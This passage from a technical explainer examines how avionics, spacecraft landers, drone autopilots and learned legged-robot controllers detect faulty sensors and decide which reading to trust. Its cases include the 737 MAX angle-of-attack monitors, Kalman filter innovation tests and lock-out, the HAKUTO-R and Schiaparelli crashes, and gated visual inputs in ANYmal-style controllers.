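Suppose the left vane reads 23° and the right vane reads 3.3°. Their residuals are 19.9° and 0.2°, so the left vane is almost certainly wrong. The residuals differ by 19.7°, the same as the readings, but the calculation adds a reference point that does not come from either vane.

The reference can be quite crude. If one vane is right, the calculated value will be closer to it as long as the calculation is wrong by less than half the gap, which in this example is nearly 10°. With a gap of 5.5°, the limit falls to 2.75°. A virtual sensor may therefore be good enough to choose between the vanes even if it is too inaccurate to fly on. It would have to be much more accurate to replace both vanes, particularly near a stall, where a few degrees matter.

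A second method uses lift. In steady flight the wings have to support the aircraft's weight, and the lift they produce depends on air density, airspeed and angle of attack. With the weight and an aerodynamic model of the wing, software can solve for the angle. It can also calculate airspeed from the angle of attack, as the Boeing 787 does. That would be useful if ice blocked all the pitot probes, as long as the angle-of-attack sensors still worked.

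### When the calculation is wrong too

Virtual sensors may share inputs with the sensors they are supposed to judge. On the 737, a bad vane can corrupt the airspeed on its side, and both methods above use airspeed. How much this matters depends on the formula. If the airspeed in the example is 10% too low, the first method gives 2.9° instead of 3.1°, which still identifies the correct sensor. The lift method is more sensitive because its angle depends on the square of the airspeed. The same error would turn an angle of 6°, measured from the angle at which the wing produces no lift, into 7.4°.

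Checks between sensors can also be circular. If software uses the angle of attack to check the airspeed, and the airspeed to check the angle of attack, the controller still has two conflicting sources and no way to tell which is wrong. It needs another relation, such as the one between pitch and flight path, preferably one that depends only slightly on the suspect reading.

Even with perfect inputs, the model may leave something out. The first formula assumes still air. If the air is rising at 5 metres per second, an aircraft climbing at the same rate is not climbing relative to the air, and its true angle of attack is 5.0°, not the 3.1° the formula gives. The table compares this case with two faults.

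| What has happened | Left vane | Right vane | Calculated angle | Residuals, left and right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left vane miscalibrated | 23.0° | 3.3° | 3.1° | 19.9° and 0.2° |
| Both vanes frozen at an earlier value | 5.0° | 5.0° | 3.1° | 1.9° and 1.9° |
| Both vanes working, air rising | 5.0° | 5.0° | 3.1° | 1.9° and 1.9° |

The last two rows are identical, although both vanes have failed in one and both are correct in the other. Waiting may help the controller tell them apart, because a gust passes and a frozen vane stays frozen, but some winds build up slowly and last. So the objection is much stronger for common-cause faults than for ties. When the two vanes' readings are far apart, a moderate error in the model does no harm. When the vanes agree with each other but not with the model, the controller has to decide whether to trust the model over every sensor it has.

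### The RECONFIGURE tests

The European research project RECONFIGURE worked on this harder problem from 2013 to 2016. The Spanish company Deimos coordinated the project, and Airbus supplied the aircraft model and fault scenarios. Goupil, Boada-Bauxell and colleagues explain in *AIRBUS efforts towards advanced real-time Fault Diagnosis and Fault Tolerant Control* that the project considered simultaneous failures of any number of an airliner's six airspeed and angle-of-attack sensors, from none to all. The software had to produce a valid value for each quantity and identify the faulty probes, within limits on false alarms and missed faults. In a related scenario, the aircraft had lost both quantities entirely and its systems had detected the loss. Airbus considered this extremely improbable but could not prove it impossible.

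The aim was to hand less over to the pilots. In existing Airbus designs, the flight controls drop to simpler modes as faults accumulate, so the aircraft gets harder to fly just as the crew has more to deal with. A reliable virtual sensor could keep the aircraft in normal mode for longer.

Rosa, Fabrizi and Kerr (2017) report in *FDI Design and Verification using a High-Fidelity Industrial Airbus Nonlinear Simulator* how the Deimos design performed. The design used simple checks on the data for obvious faults, such as an impossible jump in a reading, and a model of the aircraft for faults that could defeat a vote. They built the model from 214 simpler ones, each valid around one flight condition, and then designed a filter to react strongly to faults and weakly to wind, noise and errors in the model.

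In 2,106 simulated flights with faults, the software detected 99.7% of the faults, with four false alarms and one miss. The miss is minor because the simulation ended five seconds after the fault began. In another 2,106 flights without faults, the software raised false alarms in 2.0%, which the paper calls a clear violation of the requirements. Of these roughly 42 false alarms, 36 came from extreme headwinds or tailwinds. The software could not distinguish a wind that rose steadily by several dozen knots from a fault in which all three airspeed readings drifted away together. The last two rows of the table show the same ambiguity, which here occurred in a detailed simulation of an airliner.

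Rosa and colleagues suggest two remedies, a more accurate model of the aircraft or a higher alarm threshold, but consider neither easy. A higher threshold would also delay detection of real faults. The team deliberately chose extreme conditions to find the method's limits, so the 2% is not a rate to expect in service. But airliners do meet extreme winds, and a false alarm here could mean rejecting three correct sensors.

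The software then went to Airbus for tests based partly on real flights. Of the 16 results in the paper, six were failures at first: false alarms in three of the four cases with winds recorded in service, and missed faults in three of the five based on in-service events. The team changed the alarm threshold so that it rose with the size of the control inputs:

threshold = c + g × (size of control input)

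The constant c allows for noise and disturbances, and g sets how much extra error to tolerate when the controls move further. After this change, all 16 cases passed. But the team had adjusted the threshold after studying the cases that failed, so the second round shows that a suitable setting exists for those cases and gives little evidence of how the software would do on new ones. The first round is probably a better guide to that.

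The accuracy of the calculated airspeed and angle of attack is confidential. The paper reports only that it met Airbus's requirements and got significantly worse near the edges of the flight envelope, the range of conditions in which the aircraft can safely fly. A correct angle of attack matters most near those edges.

Little of this research has reached airliners. *Turning model-based FDIR theory into practice for aerospace and flight-critical systems* (Zolghadri, 2017) identifies few real applications beyond the Kalman filter, the standard method of combining navigation sensors. One exception, a model-based monitoring method that Zolghadri developed with Airbus, has flown on the A350 since January 2015. Zolghadri's main explanation is that manufacturers adopt a new technique only when it has a clear benefit that existing ones cannot provide. Voting among extra sensors already works well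 and fits the certification process.

Engineers can also train a neural network to estimate airspeed or angle of attack from the other measurements, which avoids the need for an explicit aerodynamic model. However, if those measurements contain no information about the wind, training cannot supply it. Rosa and colleagues note that data-driven methods may behave unpredictably in unforeseen conditions. A sensor failure is often one of these conditions. Complex learned estimators are also difficult to certify.

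### The third opinion on the 737 MAX

After the two MAX accidents, European regulators at first wanted a third source of angle-of-attack data. According to Aviation Week's Guy Norris, EASA let the aircraft return to service in January 2021 after Boeing promised to develop a "synthetic" sensor using data from different sources. *Boeing Jump-Starts 737 MAX Angle-Of-Attack System Retrofits* (Broderick, 2023) also describes the resulting system as a third source.

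In Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026), engineers describe the enhanced angle-of-attack system as five software monitors that check whether each vane behaves as it should, rather than the continuously calculated angle, like α̂ above, that the earlier description suggests. When the aircraft lifts its nose at take-off, for example, a working vane briefly swings to a high angle. Once the aircraft has built up speed, the vane should read close to zero. A bird strike can leave a vane at a very high angle and cut off its anti-icing current, so that combination points to damage.

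If a vane fails a check, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and an "AOA FAIL" message shows the pilots whether the left or right vane is at fault. The monitors can therefore identify which of two disagreeing vanes is faulty without calculating an angle. For example, if the left vane stays still at take-off while the right one swings up and back, the left vane is suspect, even if the two later differ by only a few degrees. Because the monitors test each vane against expected behaviour, they could in principle also catch two vanes that fail together, which the 5.5° comparison may miss.

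Some of these checks apply only at particular moments. None of the three that Boeing gives as examples would obviously catch a vane that froze at a plausible angle during the climb, as two probes did on the A321 from Bilbao. Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the MAX and its predecessor, and say that one of the monitors would have caught every vane failure they found. This is good evidence about the kinds of failure that have already happened. Boeing does not say how often the monitors would have rejected a working vane in the same records, which would be just as useful to know.

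The new system also has a switch that lets pilots silence the stick shaker if a false reading gets past the monitors. The controller decides first, and if it is wrong, the crew can easily stop the distraction. This requires much less of the pilots than the original design did.

Since December 2022, US law has tied these changes to the certification of the largest MAX model, the 737-10. The U.S. Code, in a section on flight crew alerting, requires a "synthetic enhanced angle-of-attack system" and a means to shut off stall warnings and overspeed alerts, or equivalent changes that the FAA approves. It sets one deadline for new aircraft and another for those already flying. The FAA certified the 737-10 on 20 October 2026, as Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, reports, and that started the clock:

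| From | What the law prohibits without the changes |
|---|---|
| 20 October 2027 | Issuing a first airworthiness certificate for any 737 MAX |
| 20 October 2029 | Operating any 737 MAX |

The rules cover every MAX model. The FAA will monitor the retrofit of US-registered aircraft already in service, under its *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025). Besides loading software, airlines should expect instructions for installing new hardware, including a new cockpit panel, according to the FAA's guidance to them, *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*. Older aircraft also need extra wiring. Boeing has to pay for the changes.

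## How does a navigation filter decide that a reading is too odd to use?

A navigation filter predicts what a sensor should show next and can leave out a reading that is too far from the prediction. It checks every reading this way, whereas the monitors on the 737 MAX compare each vane with expected behaviour at particular moments of a flight. The filter's prediction comes from its own earlier estimates, so the check works even when there is only one sensor. But if those estimates are wrong, the filter may reject accurate readings.

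### Predict, compare, correct

The standard navigation filter is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman described in 1960. For each quantity, it keeps an estimate and a variance, which describes how wrong the estimate is likely to be. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, σ.

Take altitude. The filter first predicts the current altitude, x̂, from the last estimate and the vertical speed. The prediction is less certain than the estimate it started from, so the filter increases the variance, giving P. Then a reading z arrives, from a sensor whose errors have variance R. The difference between the reading and the prediction is the innovation, ν. The filter corrects its estimate by moving part of the way towards the reading:

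ν = z − x̂

K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = x̂ + Kν

new variance = (1 − K)P

The filter weights the prediction and the reading by their precision, as with two altimeters. Suppose the prediction is 1,000 metres and the reading 1,040, each with a standard deviation of 10 metres. Then P and R are both 100, K is 0.5, and the new estimate is 1,020 metres. If the prediction had a much smaller variance, with P equal to 1, K would be about 0.01 and the reading would move the estimate by only 40 centimetres.

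A real filter tracks many quantities together, along with how their errors are related. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning* explains that this lets a satellite position also correct the estimated speed, tilt and gyroscope error. Most vehicles need the extended Kalman filter, which approximates curved relationships between these quantities with straight lines close to the current estimate.

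Those approximations are one reason to reject readings. *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, a NASA handbook (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2025), explains that a purely linear filter would not need to reject any. In an extended filter, a large innovation can push the estimate beyond the range where the approximations hold, even if the sensor's noise is exactly as specified. The other reason to reject readings is that a sensor may be faulty.

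### The innovation test

As with two altimeters, the variances of independent errors add up, so the innovation has a variance of S = P + R. The innovation test divides the squared innovation by this variance:

test statistic = ν² / S

In the example, S is 200 and the statistic is 40² / 200 = 8. If the filter's assumptions are right and the errors follow a bell curve, 99% of good readings score below 6.63 and 99.9% score below 10.83. A filter with the 99% threshold accepts gaps of up to about 36 metres, so it rejects the 1,040-metre reading. A filter with the 99.9% threshold accepts the reading because its limit is about 47 metres. For a reading made up of several numbers, such as a position in three dimensions, S becomes a matrix and the thresholds are higher.

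At the 99% threshold, the filter wrongly rejects one good reading in a hundred. At ten readings a second, that is one every ten seconds, which does little harm if the filter tests the next reading separately. The test measures only how surprising a reading is, not whether a fault or a rare true event is the more likely cause.

The test depends on S, which the filter calculates from its own model, not from the reading. *Block 8 — Fault Detection, Integrity, and HMI*, a US Air Force Academy course text, describes a sensor with a steadily growing error. The innovation grows while S stays the same, so the statistic rises and the test catches the fault.

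That works as long as other information keeps the estimate accurate. If the drifting sensor is the only one, the estimate can drift with it. Suppose K stays at 0.5, S stays at 200, and the altimeter's error grows by 1 metre per reading. Apart from noise, the innovation settles at 2 metres and the statistic at 0.02. After 100 readings, the altimeter is 100 metres wrong and the estimate about 99 metres wrong, and no reading has come near the threshold. Someone broadcasting false satellite-navigation signals can exploit the same weakness.

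S can also become too small through tuning. Engineers rarely know R exactly, so they may adjust it until S matches the spread of the innovations they observe. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) shows that counting only the accepted readings makes the sensor look less noisy than it is, because the test has already removed the largest innovations. By Or's formula, a 99% threshold makes the variance of a single-valued reading look about 7.5% too small. In the example, S would fall from 200 to 185 and the tolerated gap from 36.4 to 35.0 metres, so the filter would reject more good readings.

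The effect is small with a loose threshold. If the engineers repeat the adjustment, it settles where the filter rejects about 1.5% of good readings instead of 1%. With a 90% threshold, the variance looks 38% too small, and if P stays at 100, the second adjustment reduces R to zero. To avoid this, Or proposes correcting the observed statistics by the known factor before using them for tuning.

### How a correct sensor gets locked out

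After rejecting a reading, the filter relies only on its prediction, so its uncertainty should grow. This increases S, which makes the test more tolerant. Suppose each rejection in the example adds 20 to the variance. The table shows two cases, one where the gap stays at 40 metres and one where the estimate drifts another 5 metres from the sensor with each reading. The threshold is 6.63 in both.

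| Reading | S | Statistic, gap stays at 40 m | Statistic, gap grows by 5 m each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 8.00, rejected | 8.00, rejected |
| First later reading | 220 | 7.27, rejected | 9.20, rejected |
| Second later reading | 240 | 6.67, rejected | 10.42, rejected |
| Third later reading | 260 | 6.15, accepted | 11.63, rejected |

In the first case, the filter readmits the sensor at the third subsequent reading and moves the estimate to about 1,025 metres. If S had stayed at 200, the statistic would have stayed at 8 and the filter would have rejected the sensor indefinitely. This is called lock-out: a correct sensor stays rejected because the estimate has drifted away from it.

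The last column shows that lock-out can occur even when the tolerance grows. The statistic depends on the square of the gap, so S has to grow as fast as that square. A well-designed filter allows for this by tracking its uncertainty about speed as well as altitude. But if the filter underestimates how fast it is drifting, each rejection makes the next one more likely.

NASA's *Navigation Filter Design Best Practices* (2020) recommends several defences. One is underweighting, in which the filter gives a measurement less weight than the formula gives while the filter's own uncertainty is large, to allow for approximation errors. It also recommends that operators be able to override the rejection test and to reset the filter's variance without changing its estimate. Carpenter and D'Souza describe a three-way switch for each type of measurement. "Accept" leaves the decision to the test, while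 "inhibit" always rejects the measurement and "force" always uses it.

An operator who resets the variance is in effect deciding to believe the sensor. If the operator raises P from 100 to 10,000 in the example, the statistic drops to 0.16, K rises to 0.99, and the next reading moves the estimate almost all the way to 1,040 metres. Carpenter and D'Souza suggest such a reset when it is reasonably clear that the filter is rejecting readings because it has become overconfident, and there is still reason to think the estimate is sound. They also advise saving the filter's state periodically so that it can restart from a time before the trouble began.

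NASA has used extended Kalman filters since Apollo, including on well over a hundred Space Shuttle missions, and has never attributed a failure to one. So lock-out is avoidable, at least for an organisation with this much experience and people on the ground who can step in.

### HAKUTO-R Mission 1

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander to a rejection rule of this kind. According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), the HAKUTO-R lander began its descent from about 100 kilometres at 00:40 Japan time on 26 April 2023. A laser rangefinder measured the lander's distance from the ground. The software also calculated altitude from an inertial unit's measurements of motion, and at first the two agreed.

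The planned site was inside Atlas crater. As the lander crossed the crater's rim, the ground beneath it dropped by about 3 kilometres, and the measured altitude rose sharply. Because the measured altitude now differed too much from the estimated altitude, the software treated the rangefinder as faulty and blocked its readings from then on.

The lander then carried out the rest of its landing sequence almost perfectly, but about 5 kilometres too high. It slowed to less than 1 metre per second in an upright position when its estimated altitude was zero. It kept descending slowly on its engines, but at 1 metre per second it would have needed well over an hour to reach the ground, and it ran out of fuel first. It then fell and hit the surface at more than 100 metres per second, as SpaceNews reports.

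The rangefinder was correct throughout. The inertial unit may have been working properly too, since it measures the lander's motion and cannot sense a cliff. The mistake was treating the two as measures of the same thing, as happened with the legged robot whose lidar measures the top of the grass. A height calculated from motion matches the distance to the ground only if the software accounts for the shape of the ground. The cliff accounts for about 3 of the 5 kilometres. ispace does not explain the rest, but an inertial estimate usually drifts when nothing corrects it.

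Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, told reporters that rejecting the data was a deliberate choice to protect the lander from a failed sensor. This rule would have handled a single absurd reading without harm, but the cliff produced a long series of consistent readings, and the rule kept rejecting them. Waiting for the tolerance to grow would not have worked either. To accept a 3-kilometre gap at the 99% threshold, a filter needs a standard deviation, √S, of nearly 1.2 kilometres. With the figures from the altimeter example and ten readings a second, reaching that would take almost two hours, and the whole descent was supposed to last about one hour.

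The rule might have worked well over the original landing site, Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. But ispace changed the site after completing the critical design review in February 2021, and Mehta reports in *Moon Monday #129* that the company settled on the final site only a month before the launch in December 2022. Testing could have exposed the problem, but ispace said its many simulations did not adequately reproduce the terrain along the new route. The American company Draper developed the software, and ispace accepted the blame because of the requirements it had set.

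Signals take little more than a second to reach the Moon, and the lander stayed in contact until it crashed. The kind of "force" command NASA recommends might therefore have saved it, if the controllers had recognised the problem while the lander still had enough fuel.

Removing the protection would have been a poor response, because rangefinders do fail. ispace's second lander was lost in June 2025, and this time ispace (2025) traced the cause to the rangefinder's hardware, not the guidance software. Valid measurements arrived too late for the lander to slow down, probably because the instrument had deteriorated in flight or had never performed as well as expected. A rejection rule could not have helped, since the main problem was a lack of valid readings.

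### Schiaparelli

The European Space Agency (ESA) had lost its Schiaparelli lander on Mars seven years earlier after the lander's software did the opposite. It also detected that the altimeter and inertial data disagreed, but it accepted the altimeter readings and kept a badly wrong estimate.

*EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the official inquiry, reconstructs the lander's descent on 19 October 2016. When the parachute opened, the lander swung so fast that its rotation rate exceeded the range of the inertial unit, and the unit raised a flag. While the flag was up, the software calculated as if the lander were turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. By the time the flag cleared, the estimated attitude (which way the lander was pointing) was wrong by about 165° and showed the lander nearly upside down.

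The engineers had believed that the flag would stay set for 15 milliseconds. At 150° per second, for example, that would cause an error of only about 2°, while an error of 165° takes more than a second to build up. After the unit was delivered, nobody had tested how it behaved at saturation. The inquiry concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had stayed set for only 15 milliseconds.

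The error did its damage once the radar altimeter came on. The radar measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis, and the software converted this into altitude:

altitude = measured distance × cos(angle from vertical)

The cosine of an angle above 90° is negative, so at 165° a correct distance of 4 kilometres becomes an altitude of about −3.9 kilometres. The software checked the radar against the inertial data, and the check failed for more than five seconds. Then a time limit expired and the software used the radar anyway, because landing without it was impossible.

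That reasoning was sound but incomplete. The radar was right, but the software did not check the attitude estimate. Because the calculated altitude was negative, the conditions for the final phase of landing were already met, so the lander released its parachute and fired its thrusters. It switched them off after three seconds instead of about 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017). It was then about 3.7 kilometres up, and it hit the ground 34 seconds later at roughly 150 metres per second.

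Each lander's software had a fixed rule for which source to treat as faulty when two disagreed. On HAKUTO-R, it was the rangefinder. Schiaparelli's designers had considered only radar faults. The time limit made the software accept the radar again, but did not make it treat the attitude estimate as suspect. Readmitting a good sensor does not help much if the software keeps combining its readings with the bad estimate that caused the disagreement.

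Simple checks on the estimate itself would have revealed the error. Tolker-Nielsen recommends checking that the altitude is not negative and that it has not dropped from 3.7 kilometres to below ground in a second. The radar's echoes were also evidence of the error, because an upside-down lander would not have received them. The inquiry board thought that the software could even have used the radar to work out the lander's tilt, and that the lander might still have touched down safely. But the software needed a backup mode to do this, and it didn't have one.

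Schiaparelli's simulations also had a gap, because they left out the way a parachute's area pulsates when it opens at supersonic speed. When NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran its own, more detailed model after the crash, a significant number of cases exceeded the inertial unit's range. Engineers can learn little about an effect that their model leaves out, even if they simulate thousands of variations.

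Both landers followed hand-written rules. A learned controller with a memory of its position might keep rejecting a sensor's readings in much the same way, but it might not have a variance that an operator could reset.

### Timeouts and resets in drone autopilots

PX4 and ArduPilot, open-source autopilots used mainly on drones, both use extended Kalman filters with innovation tests, according to their public documentation. PX4 sets a limit for each type of sensor, in standard deviations, and logs a test ratio that compares the innovation with this limit. The filter rejects a reading when the ratio is above 1. In normal flight the ratios should stay below 0.5 apart from occasional spikes, so a rising ratio can give some warning before rejections begin.

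Both autopilots also limit how long a disagreement can last. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* explains that if the filter keeps rejecting satellite readings, usually for about seven seconds, it resets its position and speed to match them. The limit exists because a drone's inertial estimate is good for only a short time. An acceleration error of 0.1 metres per second squared causes a position error of about 2.5 metres after seven seconds, but 180 metres after a minute. The receiver is therefore probably at fault in a brief disagreement, but the estimate may well be at fault in a long one. If the receiver is still wrong after seven seconds, though, the reset moves the estimate to a false position.

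PX4's rule for rangefinders covers a case much like HAKUTO-R's. The documentation describes a drone flying up a slope at a constant height above the ground. The rangefinder shows no change while the inertial estimate climbs, so the filter starts rejecting the rangefinder. If the rangefinder is the active source of height, the filter resets its height to the rangefinder's value after five seconds. If other sources such as a barometer are also in use, it marks the rangefinder as faulty and continues with those. PX4 does not count the inertial unit as a source of height, because it uses inertial data only for prediction. Under this rule, a lander with just a rangefinder and an inertial unit would have accepted the new altitude five seconds after crossing the cliff, but it would also have accepted a false altitude from a broken rangefinder in the same way.

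For satellite navigation, PX4 lets the operator choose which error to risk. The "automatic" mode, which is the default, assumes that satellite readings are generally reliable and will recover after a fault. The "dead-reckoning" mode assumes that they may be lost for good, and avoids resets while the drone has another source of position or speed. The difference shows when an operator switches satellite navigation on in mid-flight:

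| Satellite readings | Automatic mode | Dead-reckoning mode |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty, far from the estimate | Resets to the false position | Rejects them |
| Correct, close to the estimate | Resets to them | Starts using them |
| Correct, far from the estimate | Resets to them | Labels them faulty |

The documentation calls the false reset potentially dangerous. The bottom right cell is a lock-out, which the designers accept in order to resist false signals. The filter receives the same information in the top and bottom rows, so no setting can handle both cases correctly without further evidence.

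As a compromise, ArduPilot can clip large innovations instead of rejecting the readings. In the altimeter example, a filter with a limit of 36 metres would treat any larger gap as 36 metres and move the estimate by 18 metres. A correct sensor can then pull the estimate back over several readings, so it is much harder to lock out. But a faulty sensor can also pull the estimate away, and ArduPilot warns that clipping makes the filter more vulnerable to satellite glitches.

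If the trouble continues, ArduPilot can stop relying on position altogether. Its failsafe triggers when two of three error scores (compass, position and speed) stay above a threshold for one second. By default, a drone in an autonomous mode that needs satellite navigation then lands where it is, though the pilot can still steer. In a real flight whose log ArduPilot published, interference, probably from a radio tower, corrupted the satellite readings and the drone switched to landing. A higher threshold makes a forced landing during a sharp but normal manoeuvre less likely, but it lets a drone stray further before it lands.

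### Running several filters at once

A reset still leaves the drone with a single estimate, but both autopilots can also run several filters in parallel, each with a different combination of sensors, and switch to the one whose readings best fit its predictions. With two inertial units and two magnetometers (electronic compasses), PX4 can run four filters, one for each pairing. According to its documentation, this can detect and isolate faults such as a saturated inertial unit. Schiaparelli had only one inertial unit, so it could not have used this method.

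ArduPilot runs parallel filters, called lanes, one for each inertial unit. ArduPilot's *EKF3 Affinity and Lane Switching* explains that the autopilot adds up each lane's errors over time relative to the lane in use, and switches when another lane has done better by a set margin. In one simulated test, the active lane's airspeed sensor stuck at a constant value, and the autopilot switched lanes when the aircraft sped up. When the second lane's sensor also stuck, the autopilot switched again as the aircraft slowed down. A stuck barometer likewise triggered a switch once the aircraft climbed.

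Parallel filters only help against faults they do not share. By default, all of ArduPilot's lanes use the same satellite receiver, barometer, compass and airspeed sensor, and differ only in their inertial units. A bad receiver affects every lane, so switching lanes does not help. Operators can assign separate sensors to different lanes if the aircraft carries them. By default, PX4 runs a single filter that can switch sensors when one stops sending data but offers less protection against one that keeps sending wrong values.

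## How do learned controllers come to trust one sensor over another?

PX4 and ArduPilot weight each reading using variances that engineers set or tune. In a learned controller, training determines how much weight each input gets, and that weight can change from moment to moment. Self-driving cars also use trained networks to combine sensor data, but legged robots are a clearer example because the same network often weights the sensor inputs and controls the legs.

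A legged robot has two main sources of information about the ground. Vision, which here means depth cameras or lidar, measures the terrain ahead. Proprioception uses joint sensors and an inertial unit to measure the robot's own posture and movement, from which software can work out where the feet have met the ground. Proprioception is dependable, but it detects a step only once a foot has hit it, so a robot that relies on it alone can't prepare for a gap or a high platform.

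### The ANYmal controller

Much later work starts from the 2022 controller that Miki and colleagues at ETH Zurich built for the four-legged robot ANYmal. They trained it in simulation, in two stages.

First, a "teacher" network learned to walk in simulation by reinforcement learning (trial and error scored by a reward). The simulator gave it information no real robot has, including the exact terrain height around each foot, the friction and the contact forces. Then a "student" network learned to imitate the teacher using only body sensing and a corrupted map of the terrain heights. When the map showed a step that wasn't there, the teacher still walked correctly because it had the true heights. If the student followed the map, its action differed from the teacher's and its training error went up. The student also had to reconstruct the true terrain from its inputs.

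The map was corrupted in fixed proportions during training. In 60% of episodes, it had ordinary noise. In 30%, it had large offsets like those caused by soft ground or a drifting position estimate. In the remaining 10%, it was so noisy that it was almost useless.

The student combines its inputs in a belief encoder, a recurrent network, which means that it carries a memory from one step to the next. Let v be the visual features, the numbers that the network computes from the terrain heights. At each step the encoder calculates

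b′, new memory = RNN(body readings, v, old memory)

α = σ(g_a(b′))

b = g_b(b′) + α ⊙ v

Here b′ is a provisional summary of the situation, g_a and g_b are small trained networks, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The symbol ⊙ means that each feature has its own multiplier. The multipliers α are the learned gate, which sets how much of the visual input passes through. The walking part of the network acts on the belief state b.

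α, the output of σ, never quite reaches 0, so the controller down-weights the map but never excludes it. The visual features also enter the recurrent network before they reach the gate, so the network keeps receiving the map even while the gate is nearly closed and can respond when the map becomes accurate again. But this also means a bad map can still affect the belief through b′.

### One step into snow

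Suppose ANYmal walks off a path onto snow that looks solid but gives way until the foot is level with the path, 20 centimetres below the surface. To keep the arithmetic simple, let one visual feature stand for the height of the ground ahead in centimetres. (Features in a trained network rarely have such a plain meaning, and the numbers are invented.)

The robot lifts its foot to step onto the snow. Before the foot lands, v is 20, the gate is at 0.9 and the rest of the network contributes 1, so the belief is 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19 centimetres. The foot then drops past the expected height. The joint sensors show the leg extending with no load on it, which in training usually happened when the map was too high. The recurrent network's summary changes, the gate drops to 0.1 and the rest of the network now contributes 0. The map still shows 20, so the belief falls to 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 2 centimetres.

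On the following steps, the memory can keep the gate low, so the controller allows for sinking. But if nothing in the map distinguishes this snow from firm ground, the robot can't avoid the first misstep, and the controller has to be steady enough to keep the robot upright.

Miki and colleagues tested this behaviour with a decoder, a network that converts the belief state back into terrain heights. When ANYmal stepped on a block of soft foam, the decoded heights dropped after its foot sank in. When the robot touched a transparent obstacle that its sensors had missed, the decoded heights rose. With its sensors covered, the robot could no longer anticipate the steps of a staircase but still climbed them. Outdoors, it walked through snow and vegetation, and it completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike in 78 minutes, close to the 76 minutes a hiking planner suggested for people.

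The hike is good evidence that the whole controller works, but it doesn't show how much the gate contributes. Miki and colleagues tested this by training the network with and without the gate, and they report the comparison in their supplement. The gate helped most when vision was reliable, though its name suggests the opposite. The likely reason is that the term α ⊙ v in the equations gives good visual data a direct route to the legs. Without it, every detail of the terrain has to pass through the recurrent network, which may blur it. Much of the controller's robustness to bad data probably comes from training on corrupted maps and from its memory.

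### What training puts into the weights

A Kalman filter weights a sensor reading by P / (P + R), where P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the sensor. In a learned controller, the mix of training examples takes the place of R in determining how much weight a sensor gets.

Take an invented case with the same 60/30/10 mix. Terrain heights vary with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and the map's errors have standard deviations of 2, 10 and 30 centimetres in the three conditions. The average error variance is

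0.6 × 2² + 0.3 × 10² + 0.1 × 30² ≈ 122

If the network cannot tell the conditions apart, the weight that minimises its squared error is 100 / (100 + 122), or 0.45. With a 90/9/1 mix, the weight would be 0.82. The difference comes entirely from the designers' guess about how often the same sensor fails.

If the network can recognise the map's condition, for example from how the last few footsteps went, it can do much better. The best weights are then 0.96 for a good map, 0.50 for an offset one and 0.10 for a useless one. Training therefore teaches the network how much to trust the map by default and which cues should change that trust. Both depend on the simulated faults, which may not match real ones.

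The reward also affects which sensor a controller comes to trust. In a 2026 controller called PROOF, for example, the teacher earned reward for matching the commanded speed and staying upright, and lost it for stumbling, wasting energy or scraping the edges of obstacles. None of these terms measures whether the camera is working. A visual feature gains influence when it improves the robot's steps, and on flat ground even a perfect camera may improve them very little.

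A learned weight therefore tracks how useful an input was for the trained task, which is different from whether the sensor is healthy. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, give a clear example. Their network estimates the uncertainty of its own visual features. When the robot jumps a gap, this uncertainty rises sharply in mid-air and falls after landing, although nothing is wrong with the camera. The edge of the gap has simply moved out of view. An engineer who treated high uncertainty as a fault alarm would send a working camera for repair. (Whether a gate value can explain a particular decision is a harder question still.)

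### Keeping balance separate from vision

Some controllers have no explicit gate. *KiVi* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the work between two modules. One uses only body sensing to estimate the robot's speed and the forces on its feet. The other combines depth images with body sensing and a short memory to estimate the terrain. The walking network receives both outputs side by side, so a bad image can spoil the terrain estimate but not the speed estimate.

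The team compared this design with a variant that calculated speed from a merged mixture of vision and body sensing. They also tested a variant without memory and an existing controller without vision. Each faced five trials per test on a real four-legged robot:

| Controller | High platform | Avoiding obstacles | Tall grass | Camera covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KiVi | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
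| Merged pathways | 4/5 | 5/5 | 3/5 | 0/5 |
| No memory | 3/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0/5 |
| Body sensing only | 0/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 | Not applicable |

KiVi's training included ordinary sensor noise and a shaking camera, but not a covered lens or tall grass. Tall grass was harder for KiVi to handle than randomly flickering light, because it made the camera consistently show a false surface that contradicted the readings from the leg sensors.

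Five successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 55%, so the difference between 5/5 and 3/5 in grass could be luck. The difference between 5/5 and 0/5 with the camera covered almost certainly isn't luck, but the separate pathways may not explain all of it. Another variant, with a different type of memory, managed 3/5 with the camera covered, and then 5/5 after twice as much training. Li and colleagues don't report training the merged variant for longer.

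Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, connect the two sources more tightly, for a robot that jumps gaps and hurdles. Body sensing sets the scale of each visual feature:

scaled features = γ(p) ⊙ F + β(p)

F stands for the features from the depth image, p for the body readings, and γ and β for trained functions. A memory network then processes the result. Images tend to blur during impacts and fast rotations. The body sensors detect both at once, so the idea is that the network can learn to give vision less weight at those moments.

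In simulation, REAL completed 78% of its courses with normal vision. Removing the scaling cut this to 44%, and removing the memory network cut it to 51%. Faults reduced it by varying amounts:

| Fault | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| Part of the view blocked | 72% |
| Dropped frames | 61% |
| No vision from 1 metre before each obstacle | 55% |
| Random noise over the image | 51% |

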